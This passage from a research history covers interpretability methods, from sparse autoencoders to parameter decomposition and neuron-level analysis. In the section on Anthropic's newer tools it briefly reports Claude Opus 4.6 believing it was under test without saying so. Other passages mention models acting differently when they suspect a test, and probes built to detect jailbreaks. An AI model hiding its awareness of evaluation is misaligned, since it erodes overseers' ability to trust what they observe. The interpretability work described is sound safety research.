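*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), published on 4 October, studied a much smaller model in far more detail. The Anthropic team trained a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons, then trained autoencoders on 8 billion of its neuron activations, whereas Cunningham and colleagues had used at most 50 million. The autoencoders' dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 entries (256 times the number of neurons), and the detailed analysis covered one with 4,096.

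More data made the features look sharper and easier to interpret. The team reset dead entries during training to match data that the autoencoder was rebuilding badly. Both fit Sharkey's later suspicion that Conjecture had undertrained its autoencoders. Bricken and colleagues argued that the typical feature in their dictionary was interpretable, and that several features they examined closely had specific effects on the model's output and did not correspond to any neuron.

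Bricken and colleagues spent a long time looking for a metric to judge whether a dictionary was correct, and found none that was satisfactory. They were the third group in a row to fail to find in real data the signal that had been clear in Conjecture's toy data. They took no position on whether models are really made of features or features are just a convenient description. However, they found similar features in different models, which suggested to them that features exist beyond any one model.

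The Anthropic team's paper also discussed building models without superposition, an alternative that Conjecture had described in its report as increasingly attractive. The team had tried this, in the extreme case by letting only one neuron be active at a time. That removed superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

Training can favor neurons that mix features. Suppose four features, A to D, are equally common, never occur together, and each determine a different next token. The model has one neuron, which is either on or off. If the neuron fires only for A, the model gets that case right but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, or 0.69. Bricken and colleagues concluded that no change of architecture would make a language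 model fully monosemantic. That conclusion ruled out the fallback in the interim report, but not systems assembled from separate parts, which Conjecture later proposed.

### Who had the idea first

The method predates the work of all these groups. Sparse coding dates from the 1990s, and researchers were training sparse autoencoders long before large language models existed. Conjecture was also not the first to look for sparse features inside a language model. In 2021 Zeyu Yun, Yubei Chen, Bruno Olshausen and Yann LeCun applied sparse dictionary learning to all the residual stream layers of a transformer at once, an approach Cunningham and colleagues describe as similar to theirs.

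Conjecture contributed evidence that the simplest version of a sparse autoencoder could recover overlapping directions, using data where the correct directions were known. It also contributed a way to score the recovery. Cunningham and colleagues say Conjecture's report motivated their work.

Conjecture's influence on Anthropic is harder to judge. In September 2022, Elhage and colleagues had suggested searching for overlapping directions, and Tristan Hume's comment on Conjecture's interim report shows that Anthropic was already training autoencoders when the report appeared. Bricken and colleagues credit "interim reports which independently investigated" the method and call their autoencoder similar to the one in Conjecture's report.

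But the two groups were in contact. Trenton Bricken, the paper's first author, had given Conjecture comments on *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* and later replicated its toy results, according to *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*. Conjecture's experiment with denoising autoencoders, in turn, followed up a 2022 paper by Bricken. Anthropic most likely reached the idea on its own, and Conjecture's report probably gave it more reason to think the simple version was good enough.

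Later accounts have sometimes omitted this history. Anthropic's information sheet *Unlocking AI understanding* credits the company's team with pioneering dictionary learning for AI models, leaving out both Yun and colleagues and Conjecture. By contrast, *Understanding and Steering Llama 3*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, lists Conjecture's report first among its sources for the method.

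### Large models in 2024

In 2024 Anthropic applied sparse autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet, OpenAI to GPT-4 and Google DeepMind to its open Gemma models. The largest Claude dictionary had 34 million features, some of which responded to the same idea in several languages and in images, according to Feedbagel's *Anthropic researchers extract interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet using sparse autoencoders* (2026). Researchers could also steer the model by changing these features. The Google DeepMind interpretability team's two main goals that year were scaling up sparse autoencoders and studying how they behave. Conjecture's fear that extracting a model's features might take more computing than training the model had begun to look exaggerated. Each of Cunningham and colleagues' runs took less than an hour on one graphics processor and orders of magnitude less computing than the original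 training, although a large model still requires considerable computing.

### Is there only one right dictionary?

Conjecture's agreement test relied on there being only one correct dictionary. The dictionaries in the interim report mostly did not match one another, and the team hoped longer training might fix this.

In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose found that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features if they start from different random values. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026) concludes that two autoencoders can look equally good on the usual measures and still learn different features. One of its tests measures how much of a model's predictive ability survives when an autoencoder's reconstructions replace the model's activations. Training on ten times as much randomly chosen data raised that share only from 97.2% to 97.7%.

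Two dictionaries could disagree without either being wrong if a model has millions of features and each dictionary finds different ones. Huben had already suggested that Conjecture's small dictionaries were learning the common features and leaving out the rest. To tell incomplete dictionaries from incorrect ones, researchers have to go back to synthetic data, where they know the true features.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested recovery on much harder data than Conjecture's and scored it with the same measure, cosine similarity.

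| | Conjecture (2022) | Korznikov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions | 256 | 100 |
| True features | 512 | 3,200 |
| Features per dimension | 2 | 32 |
| Features active at once, on average | 5 | 20 |
| Typical interference, relative to a feature's average strength | About a sixth | Nearly half |

They gave four modern types of autoencoder the correct dictionary size and number of active features. When all features were equally common, a TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. The other three types' reconstructions explained about two-thirds of the explainable variance in the data, but they recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, found only 3 of the 3,200 features with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

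In a more realistic version, the most common features appeared in about one data point in 16 and the rarest in one in 300,000. TopK now recovered 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. In data like this, the most common fifth or so of the features account for about five-sixths of all feature occurrences, so an autoencoder can rebuild most of the data without learning the rest.

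Conjecture's team had anticipated this. In their report, they listed too little superposition and too little variation in how often features occur among the possible reasons the toy data behaved differently from the language model. They also warned that an autoencoder could reconstruct the data well without finding the right features.

The best evidence in defense of sparse autoencoders is TopK's near-perfect score on the evenly distributed data. It shows that the information needed to find the features is present even at 32 features per dimension, so at least some of the failures come from how people train autoencoders rather than from the idea itself. Research on this continues, and *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) aims for an autoencoder whose features would be uniquely determined by the data. But a language model's rare features may well be the ones that matter most for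 safety, since a model is unlikely to plan a deception as often as one sentence in 16.

### Interpretable features in random networks

Black and colleagues checked some of the polytope paper's results against an untrained copy of the network. Conjecture's sparse autoencoder report had no such control. Bricken and colleagues ran one by giving their one-layer model random weights, and found mostly features for single tokens. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, tested much larger models. They replaced the trained weights of Pythia models, which ranged from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with random numbers and trained autoencoders on the activations.

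For each autoencoder, a language model wrote descriptions of 100 features and then used them to judge which highlighted words in a text had activated each feature. Features from random models scored about as well as those from trained models, while a control that gave each token fresh random numbers every time it appeared scored much worse. A high interpretability score therefore can't show that an autoencoder has found something the model learned.

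Part of the explanation is that a random network preserves much of the structure of its input text. Suppose the model's input is already a mixture of a few sparse features, x = Dz, where z lists the feature strengths. Multiplying it by any matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the feature directions but not the sparse list z, so an autoencoder can still find z.

Heap and colleagues found one clear difference between trained and random models. In trained models, the features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract ideas, while in random models they stayed tied to one token or a few. This supports the view that autoencoders trained on real models pick up something learned that the standard scores miss. However, most of the features Conjecture listed in April 2023 concerned a single token, so a random network might have produced many of them.

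Korznikov and colleagues ran a related check in which they left the language model, Gemma-2-2B, unchanged and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. In one version, the dictionary directions stayed at their random starting values. In another, the encoder's directions stayed at their random starting values, so chance largely decided what each entry responded to. A third let the dictionary directions move, but only within 37 degrees of where they began. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for normal ones, 0.69 against 0.72 for picking out known concepts with a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts.

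This undermines the scores and, to a slightly lesser degree, the autoencoders. A frozen dictionary still has a trained encoder, which can learn to fire on something sensible. The third version also had plenty of room to learn, even with its 37-degree limit. Within that limit, a direction that starts at right angles to a real feature can reach a cosine of 0.6 with it, whereas two random directions in this model typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The experiment does show that a good result on these tests, including the kind of description score that Cunningham and colleagues relied on, is not enough to establish that a dictionary has found the model's features.

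### Useful for what?

The dictionaries can also be judged by whether they help with practical work, regardless of whether they contain true features. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this by trying to detect harmful intent in prompts, including those disguised by jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safety training. They compared detectors built from sparse autoencoder features with a linear probe, a single direction fitted to labelled examples. They kept some jailbreaks out of the training data to see which detector would cope better with new ones.

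The researchers had expected the autoencoder to do well because a detector that uses only a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns. But the probe did much better and was almost perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. No single autoencoder feature could fit even the training examples. A detector with about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the new jailbreaks. Further training on chat data closed about half the gap.

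A probe that saw only the autoencoder's reconstructions also did worse than one that saw the original activations, so the autoencoder discarded information about harmful intent. The rise in perplexity that Cunningham and colleagues reported had been an early sign of the same loss. Smith and colleagues could not say whether the model lacked a single concept of harmful intent or the autoencoder had missed it, but they thought the result was evidence against using autoencoders for such tasks in either case.

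Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, reached a similar conclusion about using autoencoders to classify text. According to *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, promising results for autoencoders kept disappearing once the team worked hard to find a strong, simple method to compare them with. The study shares two authors, Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan, with Google DeepMind's. Kantamneni's team had wanted the method to succeed, and Google DeepMind's had put a lot of work into it, so bias against it is unlikely to explain the negative results.

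These results fit Sharkey's earlier suspicion that the method misses the features that matter most to the network. Smith and colleagues referred readers to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) for a longer list of the method's faults. Sharkey, who had done most to start this line of work, was by then one of its better-informed critics and was developing parameter decomposition, which splits up a network's weights instead of its activations.

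Google DeepMind's team stopped giving priority to basic research on sparse autoencoders but still thought they could be useful. The team had used autoencoder features to discover that its harmful and harmless prompts differed in trivial ways, such as whether the text ended in a bracket, and had then fixed the data. (Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could also reveal such differences.) The DeepMind team thought autoencoders were most promising for exploring a strange behaviour when the researcher doesn't yet know what to look for. A probe can't help much there, because someone must first label examples of what it should detect. The team also noted that Matryoshka autoencoders, which make a small change to the loss, had greatly reduced one known fault, and acknowledged that it is extremely hard to tell a fundamental flaw from a fixable one.

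The probe was also nearly perfect, so no interpretability method could have beaten it by much, and detecting harmful intent was a poor task for showing what autoencoders add. That is a fair excuse for one experiment but a weaker one for the whole record, since supporters have had years to pick tasks that suit the method. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a critical survey from October 2026, treats recoverability, interpretability and utility as three separate subjects. It cites recent attempts to use autoencoders for search and for filtering training data, which could turn out to be useful even if the features are not the model's own.

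### The return of the neuron

All of this work assumes that neurons are too muddled to study directly. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, now at Goodfire, disputed that assumption in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata had helped find the best-known example of superposition, a circuit in InceptionV1 that seemed to spread a car feature across dog neurons, but now thinks this was a misreading because no later neuron reads that combination back out.

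On this account, the late layers of InceptionV1 were hard to interpret because of flaws in the architecture. Conjecture's example of a polysemantic neuron, which responded to dogs' noses and metal poles, came from one of those layers. Cammarata found that after ordinary improvements to the design, with no change in size or training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret.

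The evidence for language models is more preliminary. Bricken and colleagues had rated the median neuron in their one-layer model 0 out of 14 for interpretability. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. Many neurons that seem to detect a mixture of things turn out to have started with one and extended from it. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

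*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), a companion study by Tigges, Kowal, Cammarata and others at Goodfire, tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the model's neuron activations on each run raised its loss by only 2.9%. Using written descriptions of neurons, a second model could distinguish passages that made a neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy.

These results count against the idea that individual neurons can't be interpreted, but they aren't conclusive. Cammarata says that the 90% figure depends on what counts as "one job" and how far one looks into weak activations. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* calls the work controversial. And the residual stream, where Cunningham and colleagues did most of their work,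 has no neurons. They found its individual dimensions no easier to interpret than random directions, so interpreting it still requires a way to find meaningful directions. If Cammarata is right, Conjecture's team was solving a problem that mostly doesn't occur in feedforward layers, which were the layers it studied.

### What the large teams use now

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has given up on complete reverse engineering. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains that the team now tries to solve specific safety problems directly, using whatever works. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda called the pursuit of near-complete understanding basically useless for studying how models behave when they suspect a test. Subtracting a model's activations on one prompt from its activations on another had worked instead.

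Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in the same direction. Its long-term aim had been to break models down into interpretable components and describe how they interact. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had shifted over the past year towards work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people need a way to check for it inside the network.

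Two of Anthropic's newer tools put activations into words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one copy of a language model to describe an activation in ordinary text and a second copy to rebuild the activation from that text. The method is still an autoencoder, but it uses language instead of a dictionary. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, it revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Anthropic developed the method because, as its *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains, older tools such as sparse autoencoders had taught the company a great deal, but their output still needed expert interpretation.

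The new tool has the same problem as the old one. Its training rewards only accurate reconstruction and does not directly require the text to be true, so the researchers confirm important findings by other methods.

The second tool is the Jacobian lens. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) uses it to find the concepts a model is ready to put into words. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly, and the lens averages many of these into one linear map per layer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) improved the lens in *Circuits Updates* by grouping similar activations and fitting a separate map to each group before combining the maps. This loosely resembles the polytope lens, which also gave each region of activation space its own linear function.

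Sparse autoencoders remain in use alongside these tools. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) called them "a valuable tool" and introduced a version that works on averages over a whole conversational turn. The May *Circuits Updates* (2026) reported that a feature's connections to later parts of the network help predict whether changing it will steer the model, which implies that changing some features does not.

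## Where the researchers went, and parameter decomposition

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, who wrote Conjecture's report on sparse autoencoders, had left the company by the time the method became popular in the autumn of 2023. All three helped to start Apollo Research, a London organisation that tries to prevent the use of deceptive AI systems. Sharkey and Braun then stopped looking for features in a network's activations and began splitting up its weights, and they later continued this work at Goodfire.

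### After Conjecture

The most exact dates come from the CV of Beren Millidge, who became Conjecture's head of research in September 2022, managed four full-time researchers and two interns, and left in May 2023. That was at least two months after the company announced its turn to cognitive emulation. Millidge was one of Apollo's four cofounders but left in July 2023, then started Zyphra in Palo Alto. Millidge now leads Zyphra's technical teams and describes it as "an open superintelligence company". Its publications include Zamba, a language model with 7 billion parameters, which is the kind of capabilities work that Conjecture's secrecy policy was meant to slow down.

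Sharkey was Apollo's chief strategy officer and is now a principal investigator at Goodfire, according to *Lee Sharkey*, his mentor page at MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. Braun, whose page *About me* mentions work on sparse coding and the polytope lens at Conjecture, was a founding member and lead engineer of Apollo. Neither page gives the date its subject left Conjecture, but the company's critics reported in June 2023 that Sharkey had left. A paper the two published in January 2025 lists Apollo as their employer and one from June lists Goodfire, so both moved in the first half of that year.

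At least three others who wrote the polytope paper went to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Sid Black, who resigned as a director of Conjecture in December 2023, joined the institute to build tests of how much AI agents can do on their own, according to MATS's *Sid Black*. More recently Black has posted work from the institute's Model Transparency team, which also released a tool for probing and steering open models 8 to 44 times faster on a single graphics processor. MATS's *Jacob Merizian* lists Merizian as a research scientist who leads a workstream there. Eric Winsor, who wrote the LayerNorm study, helps test the safeguards of frontier models, according to MATS. The biographies of Merizian and Winsor don't mention Conjecture, and none of the three biographies gives a starting date at the institute.

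Black and Winsor have therefore both worked on the kind of testing that Conjecture's leaders had been unenthusiastic about.

### From activations to weights

Sharkey posted the first version of the new method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), on 25 January 2025. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a long survey of the field's difficulties by Sharkey and 28 others, followed four days later.

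In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) relied on the survey for much of their case against sparse autoencoders. Besides the reconstruction errors and the lack of one standard dictionary, they objected that autoencoders do not explain why features lie where they do relative to one another, and that beyond a certain point sparser descriptions may not be easier to understand. Some of the evidence came from *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, which Sharkey co-authored and which ML Anthology's *Sharkey, Lee* lists under 2025.

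A more basic complaint is that an autoencoder never examines the network's parameters, which do the computing. Goodfire wrote that these methods treat each layer's parameters as a black box and observe only the inputs and outputs. Someone with a perfect dictionary for two successive layers would know that "wheel" in the first tends to precede "car" in the second, but would still have to work out which weights compute one from the other.

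Braun and colleagues proposed starting from the weights. A model that has learned that the sky is blue may store this fact in weights scattered over many neurons in several layers, but they argue that together these weights form a single direction in the space of all the network's weights. Removing that part of the weights should make the model worse at questions about the sky without affecting how it handles unrelated text, such as a soup recipe. Their method is designed to find parts that behave like this.

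### How the first version worked

Call the full list of a network's weights θ. APD writes it as a sum of C lists of the same length, called parameter components:

θ ≈ P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

Infinitely many sets of components add up to θ, so the method needs further conditions to choose between them. It trains the components on three losses at once:

- **Faithfulness** is the average squared difference between θ and the sum of the components.
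- **Minimality** is the difference between the network's normal output and its output when it runs on only the k most important components for that input.
- **Simplicity** penalises components that involve more layers, or more separate directions in a layer, than they need.

The method runs the network and uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output, because testing every combination of removals directly would take far too long. It then adds up the k most important components, runs the network again with only that sum as its parameters, and adjusts those components to bring the two outputs closer.

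The simplicity loss raises the singular values of each active component's matrices to a power p between 0 and 1, then adds them up. With p = ½, a matrix with one singular value of 1.41 has a loss of 1.19, while a matrix of the same overall size with two singular values of 1 has a loss of 2. Training therefore favours matrices with one input direction and one output direction. Without this loss, the whole network could count as one component, which would be perfectly faithful and would need only one component per input.

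The earlier example of three features in a plane shows what the method should find. The weight matrix W has a column for each feature, and the natural components are three matrices that each keep one column and set the others to zero. If only A is present, component A alone gives the same output as the full network, so the other two are unnecessary. If A and B are both present, both of their components are necessary, but component C is still unnecessary. Singular value decomposition could split W into at most two parts.

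Braun and colleagues tested APD on toy networks whose mechanisms they knew. In Anthropic's model of superposition, they scored the components with MMCS, the measure from Conjecture's 2022 report. The score was 0.998 for 5 features in 2 dimensions and 0.996 for 40 features in 10, so the directions were almost exactly right. The components were too short, at about 89% and 94% of the true lengths. Since the components added up to the original weights, the missing parts must have ended up in the wrong components.

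The second toy network had to compute 100 functions of the form x + ReLU(x) with only 50 neurons, so each neuron helped compute several. APD found a component for each function. The output hardly changed when the researchers removed half the components but kept those for the active inputs. It became much worse when they removed those too. Some components also partly computed a second function. This was more common in the third network, which spread the 50 neurons over two layers. Even so, a single component could describe a computation that crossed from one layer to the next, which an autoencoder trained on one layer can't do.

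The method needed far too much memory and computation for a language model. Each component has as many numbers as the network has weights, so 10,000 components for a network with 28 million weights would contain 280 billion numbers. The gradient step also needs a separate backward pass for each output, and a language model has an output for every token in its vocabulary, often 50,000 or more. Braun and colleagues hoped that random sampling might reduce this to one pass.

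APD was also hard to tune. The user has to choose k, and a value too high for a given batch of data spreads one function over several components. Training on the 5-feature network was "very brittle" and worked only after the team changed how it calculated importance.

### Learning what can be removed

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, agreed that APD was impractical, and replaced its most expensive parts. The new method splits each weight matrix separately, into subcomponents that read one direction v and write one direction u:

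W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

This resembles the sum in singular value decomposition, except that the directions need not be at right angles and there can be more of them than the matrix has rows or columns. It also requires far fewer numbers per part than APD. In a feedforward layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 neurons, a subcomponent takes 3,840 numbers, while an APD component would need one for every weight in the network. Researchers can later group subcomponents from different matrices if they seem to belong together.

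A second network now predicts how important each subcomponent is for a given input, so nobody has to choose k. Its prediction g lies between 0 and 1 and limits how much of the subcomponent training can remove. Training multiplies the subcomponent by

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. If g is 1, then m is always 1 and the subcomponent stays whole. If g is 0, m can be anything from 0 to 1. A penalty pushes every g towards zero, but if the importance network calls a subcomponent unimportant when the model needs it, the random removals damage the output and training raises g again.

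Removing random amounts is a stricter test than removing everything unimportant at once. Suppose one subcomponent adds 3 to an output and another subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, so both could pass as unimportant. Removing 20% of one and 90% of the other shifts the output by 2.1, which shows that the model relied on the two cancelling out.

On toy models, the new method found the known mechanisms more accurately than APD and without shrinking them. It could also handle slightly larger networks, but not yet a whole language model.

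### Decomposing a small language model

On 5 May 2026, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues published *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, which described a third version, called adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). They applied it to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters that they had trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text.

VPD adds an adversary, which searches for the combination of removals that damages the output most. Random removals can miss a problem because their effects tend to cancel. For example, if half of 100 supposedly unimportant subcomponents each add 0.1 to an output and the other half each subtract 0.1, random values of m typically shift the output by about 0.3 from its average. An adversary that keeps the positive subcomponents and removes the negative ones shifts it by 5.

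The other important addition is a penalty on frequent use. Suppose two unrelated mechanisms can share one subcomponent, and each is needed on 100 tokens in a batch. The ordinary importance penalty is the same whether they share or not. The new term multiplies each use of a subcomponent by the logarithm (base 2) of one plus its total uses in the batch. The penalty is therefore 200 × 7.65, or 1,530, for a shared subcomponent, and 1,332 in total for two separate ones, so training can lower the loss by giving each mechanism its own subcomponent.

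The team decomposed 24 weight matrices, leaving out those that convert tokens to activations and back. It supplied 38,912 subcomponents, and training used 9,972 of them, of which about 205 were important for any one token. When the model ran on only the important ones, its loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94. The original model had reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training, so the important subcomponents leave out much of what it learned later. The equivalent figure was about 10% when an OpenAI autoencoder with 16 million entries replaced one layer of GPT-4. Bushnaq and colleagues warned that comparing such different models this way may not be fair.

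The most encouraging result is that VPD leaves spare capacity unused. Conjecture had hoped to use such dead entries to count a model's features, but couldn't find them in its language model in 2022. When the VPD team varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the original, the number active at least once in a million tokens stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. Transcoders, sparse networks that imitate a feedforward layer, used almost every available entry and split broad features into narrower ones. Sparse autoencoders never produced a stable count on a language model, though a stable count doesn't prove that the subcomponents are the right ones.

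The methods were closer on other measures. The researchers gave a language model sets of passages in which all but one activated the same subcomponent. It could pick out the odd passage about as easily as it could in the same test of ordinary transcoders, provided the researchers ignored importance values below 0.1. VPD reproduced the original model's predictions better at a given level of sparsity, but this advantage disappeared when the team trained both kinds of method on the same objective.

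VPD also works on attention layers, which had been a weak point of the polytope lens and of most later tools. In the second layer, one subcomponent of the query matrix (applied to the token that is attending) and one of the key matrix (applied to the tokens it can attend to) together make the model attend to the most recent tokens. Researchers usually attribute this behavior to a single "previous token head". Here several heads did it, and removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all of them.

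### Six parts or 150

How much a decomposition explains depends heavily on how rigorously it is tested. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the smallest set of subcomponents that could make this prediction and found six. Four form a chain that carries something like femaleness from "princess" to the next word, and the other two detect the verb and signal that a pronoun may follow. With everything else removed, the model gives "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than in the full model.

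This explanation is readable but incomplete. The six subcomponents are enough to produce the word, but when an adversary chooses which of the remaining subcomponents to put back, and how much of each, the word's probability falls below 0.0005. This happens because the model also contains many subcomponents that would favour other words, and others that suppress those. When the researchers repeated the search with an adversary, they found a set of 150 subcomponents that kept the probability at 0.443 under the same attack. They traced the two main routes through this set and didn't try to explain the rest.

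They think the same fault affects much of the research that finds small circuits by switching off parts of a network. If they are right, many published circuits are enough to produce an answer but leave out most of what the model does to reach it. Ahmad and colleagues' finding that 9% of GPT-2's singular directions could almost reproduce one behaviour may need this qualification too.

It is unclear how strict the test should be. After 20 steps of searching, the attack on the whole decomposition had changed the model's predictions moderately, with a KL divergence (a measure of how far two sets of predictions differ) of 0.83. After 320 steps the divergence was 40, compared with 67 when every weight matrix is deleted. Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness than this, but not complete robustness, because an adversary can add up tiny amounts of interference that would never matter in practice.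 They suggest requiring robustness only to removals that someone might want to make. This is sensible for a given task, but it makes the number of parts in an explanation depend partly on what its user plans to do.

The team also edited the model by hand. They chose a subcomponent that was active at the start of emoticons and changed its output direction so that the model would finish them as surprised faces, such as ":o". The edit worked, with some side effects elsewhere. A conventional method that trained a small weight update on 947 examples did better in every respect. With only 10 examples, it still caused less damage to nearby text than the manual edit did, though more to text in general. The researchers admitted to choosing a task that suited their method. Still, they had changed one identified part of a finished model in a way that an engineer can inspect and undo, which is close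 to what Leahy and Alfour had wanted when they called reverse engineering hopeless.

### Whether it will scale

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the forum post that announced VPD, called the approach "more-or-less ready" for use at scale on models people care about. Later papers give less optimistic assessments. In July 2026, Vigouroux and Sharkey wrote in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* that scaling the approach to large models was "a costly and risky endeavor" because of the computing power required.

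Their alternative decomposes only the part of a network that handles chosen inputs, from a single prompt to a large task, and leaves the rest in one catch-all component. They took a four-block transformer and extracted a smaller model that handles only CSS, the language for styling web pages. This is a practical compromise for someone who already knows which behaviour to study, but it doesn't provide the complete inventory that Elhage and colleagues had wanted, because an unexpected mechanism, such as one for deception, would stay in the catch-all component.

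*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), a September paper that presents a competing method, is harsher. It calls the four-layer model a toy and reports that in larger models VPD's parts are uninterpretable and work poorly for editing. Its authors have an obvious interest in this comparison, and VPD is so sensitive to its settings that it may do badly when other people run it. But VPD's developers still need to show good results on a larger model, and they list scaling as future work. The competing method covers all 72 main weight matrices in GPT-2 small. The paper's full title describes the method as "grounded in activation space", so it partly reverses the move that Sharkey and Braun had made.

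Some limits don't depend on size. The method tells mechanisms apart by the inputs on which the model needs them, so it struggles with mechanisms that are always in use. A reply under *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* conceded this when discussing the two subcomponents for attending to recent tokens, which are active on nearly every token. If several such circuits shared a layer, the method would have trouble separating them. Some subcomponents also seemed to do two unrelated jobs, depending on whether their input was positive or negative. The importance network is itself a transformer that takes in activations from every layer of the model, so how it computes a part's importance is as hard to interpret as anything in the original model.

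Parameter decomposition also has a competitor at Goodfire that takes less compute. If Cammarata is right that most neurons have one main function, researchers may not need to learn new parts. Braun and colleagues had rejected a neuron-by-neuron account in 2025 because, although accurate, it was too long and full of polysemantic parts. But the four-layer model has 12,288 feedforward neurons, not many more than the 9,972 subcomponents that replaced all its decomposed weights. Tigges and colleagues kept about 8% of a much larger model's neuron activations and raised its loss by 2.9%, whereas keeping 2% of VPD's subcomponents raised the loss by 8.5%. The models and tests are too different for these figures to show whether neurons or subcomponents are the better starting point.

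### The polytope complaint, four years on

Black and colleagues objected in 2022 that directions don't account for the nonlinear steps in a network. Parameter decomposition addresses part of this objection. Although each subcomponent is linear, the method identifies which weights matter by running the real network, including its nonlinear steps.

In the simplest cases, it recovers the same information as a spline code. One example is the earlier network with two neurons, h1 = ReLU(x1 − 1) and h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 2), if we treat each neuron's weights as one subcomponent and leave the constants alone.

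| Input | Spline code | Are the first neuron's weights needed? | Are the second's? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.1) | 00 | No | No |
| (1.5, 0.3) | 10 | Yes | No |
| (2.5, 0.5) | 11 | Yes | Yes |

At (1.5, 0.3), the second neuron's total is −0.2. Removing any share of its weights moves the total closer to −2, so the neuron stays off and the output doesn't change. The pattern of needed weights therefore matches the spline code. The pattern and the code would differ if a later layer ignored h2. The code for the last input would still be 11, but the second neuron's weights would no longer be needed. Conjecture's Hamming distance would still count that neuron.

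Several subcomponents can also be active at once, so they can combine in a way that clusters of polytopes could not. The method also doesn't need sharp boundaries. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a model that uses GELU and attention, the two features of language models that fitted the polytope theory worst.

It doesn't yet explain what happens at the nonlinear step itself. For example, a "car" neuron with a threshold of 1 might receive 0.7 from a wheel detector and 0.7 from a window detector. Its output is 0.4, and removing either input reduces that to zero, so the neuron responds only when both are present. The graphs in the 2026 paper measure influence with gradients, which would assign 0.7 to each detector. Such a graph would show that both detectors contribute, but not that the neuron requires both.

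Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs track how strongly one part influences another on a given prompt, but can't be used to compute the model's output. They have some preliminary evidence that subcomponents interact in fairly simple ways, perhaps because a model in which everything interacted would have few removable parts. If that holds up, the remaining work, which Nanda described in the 2022 dispute, may be manageable.
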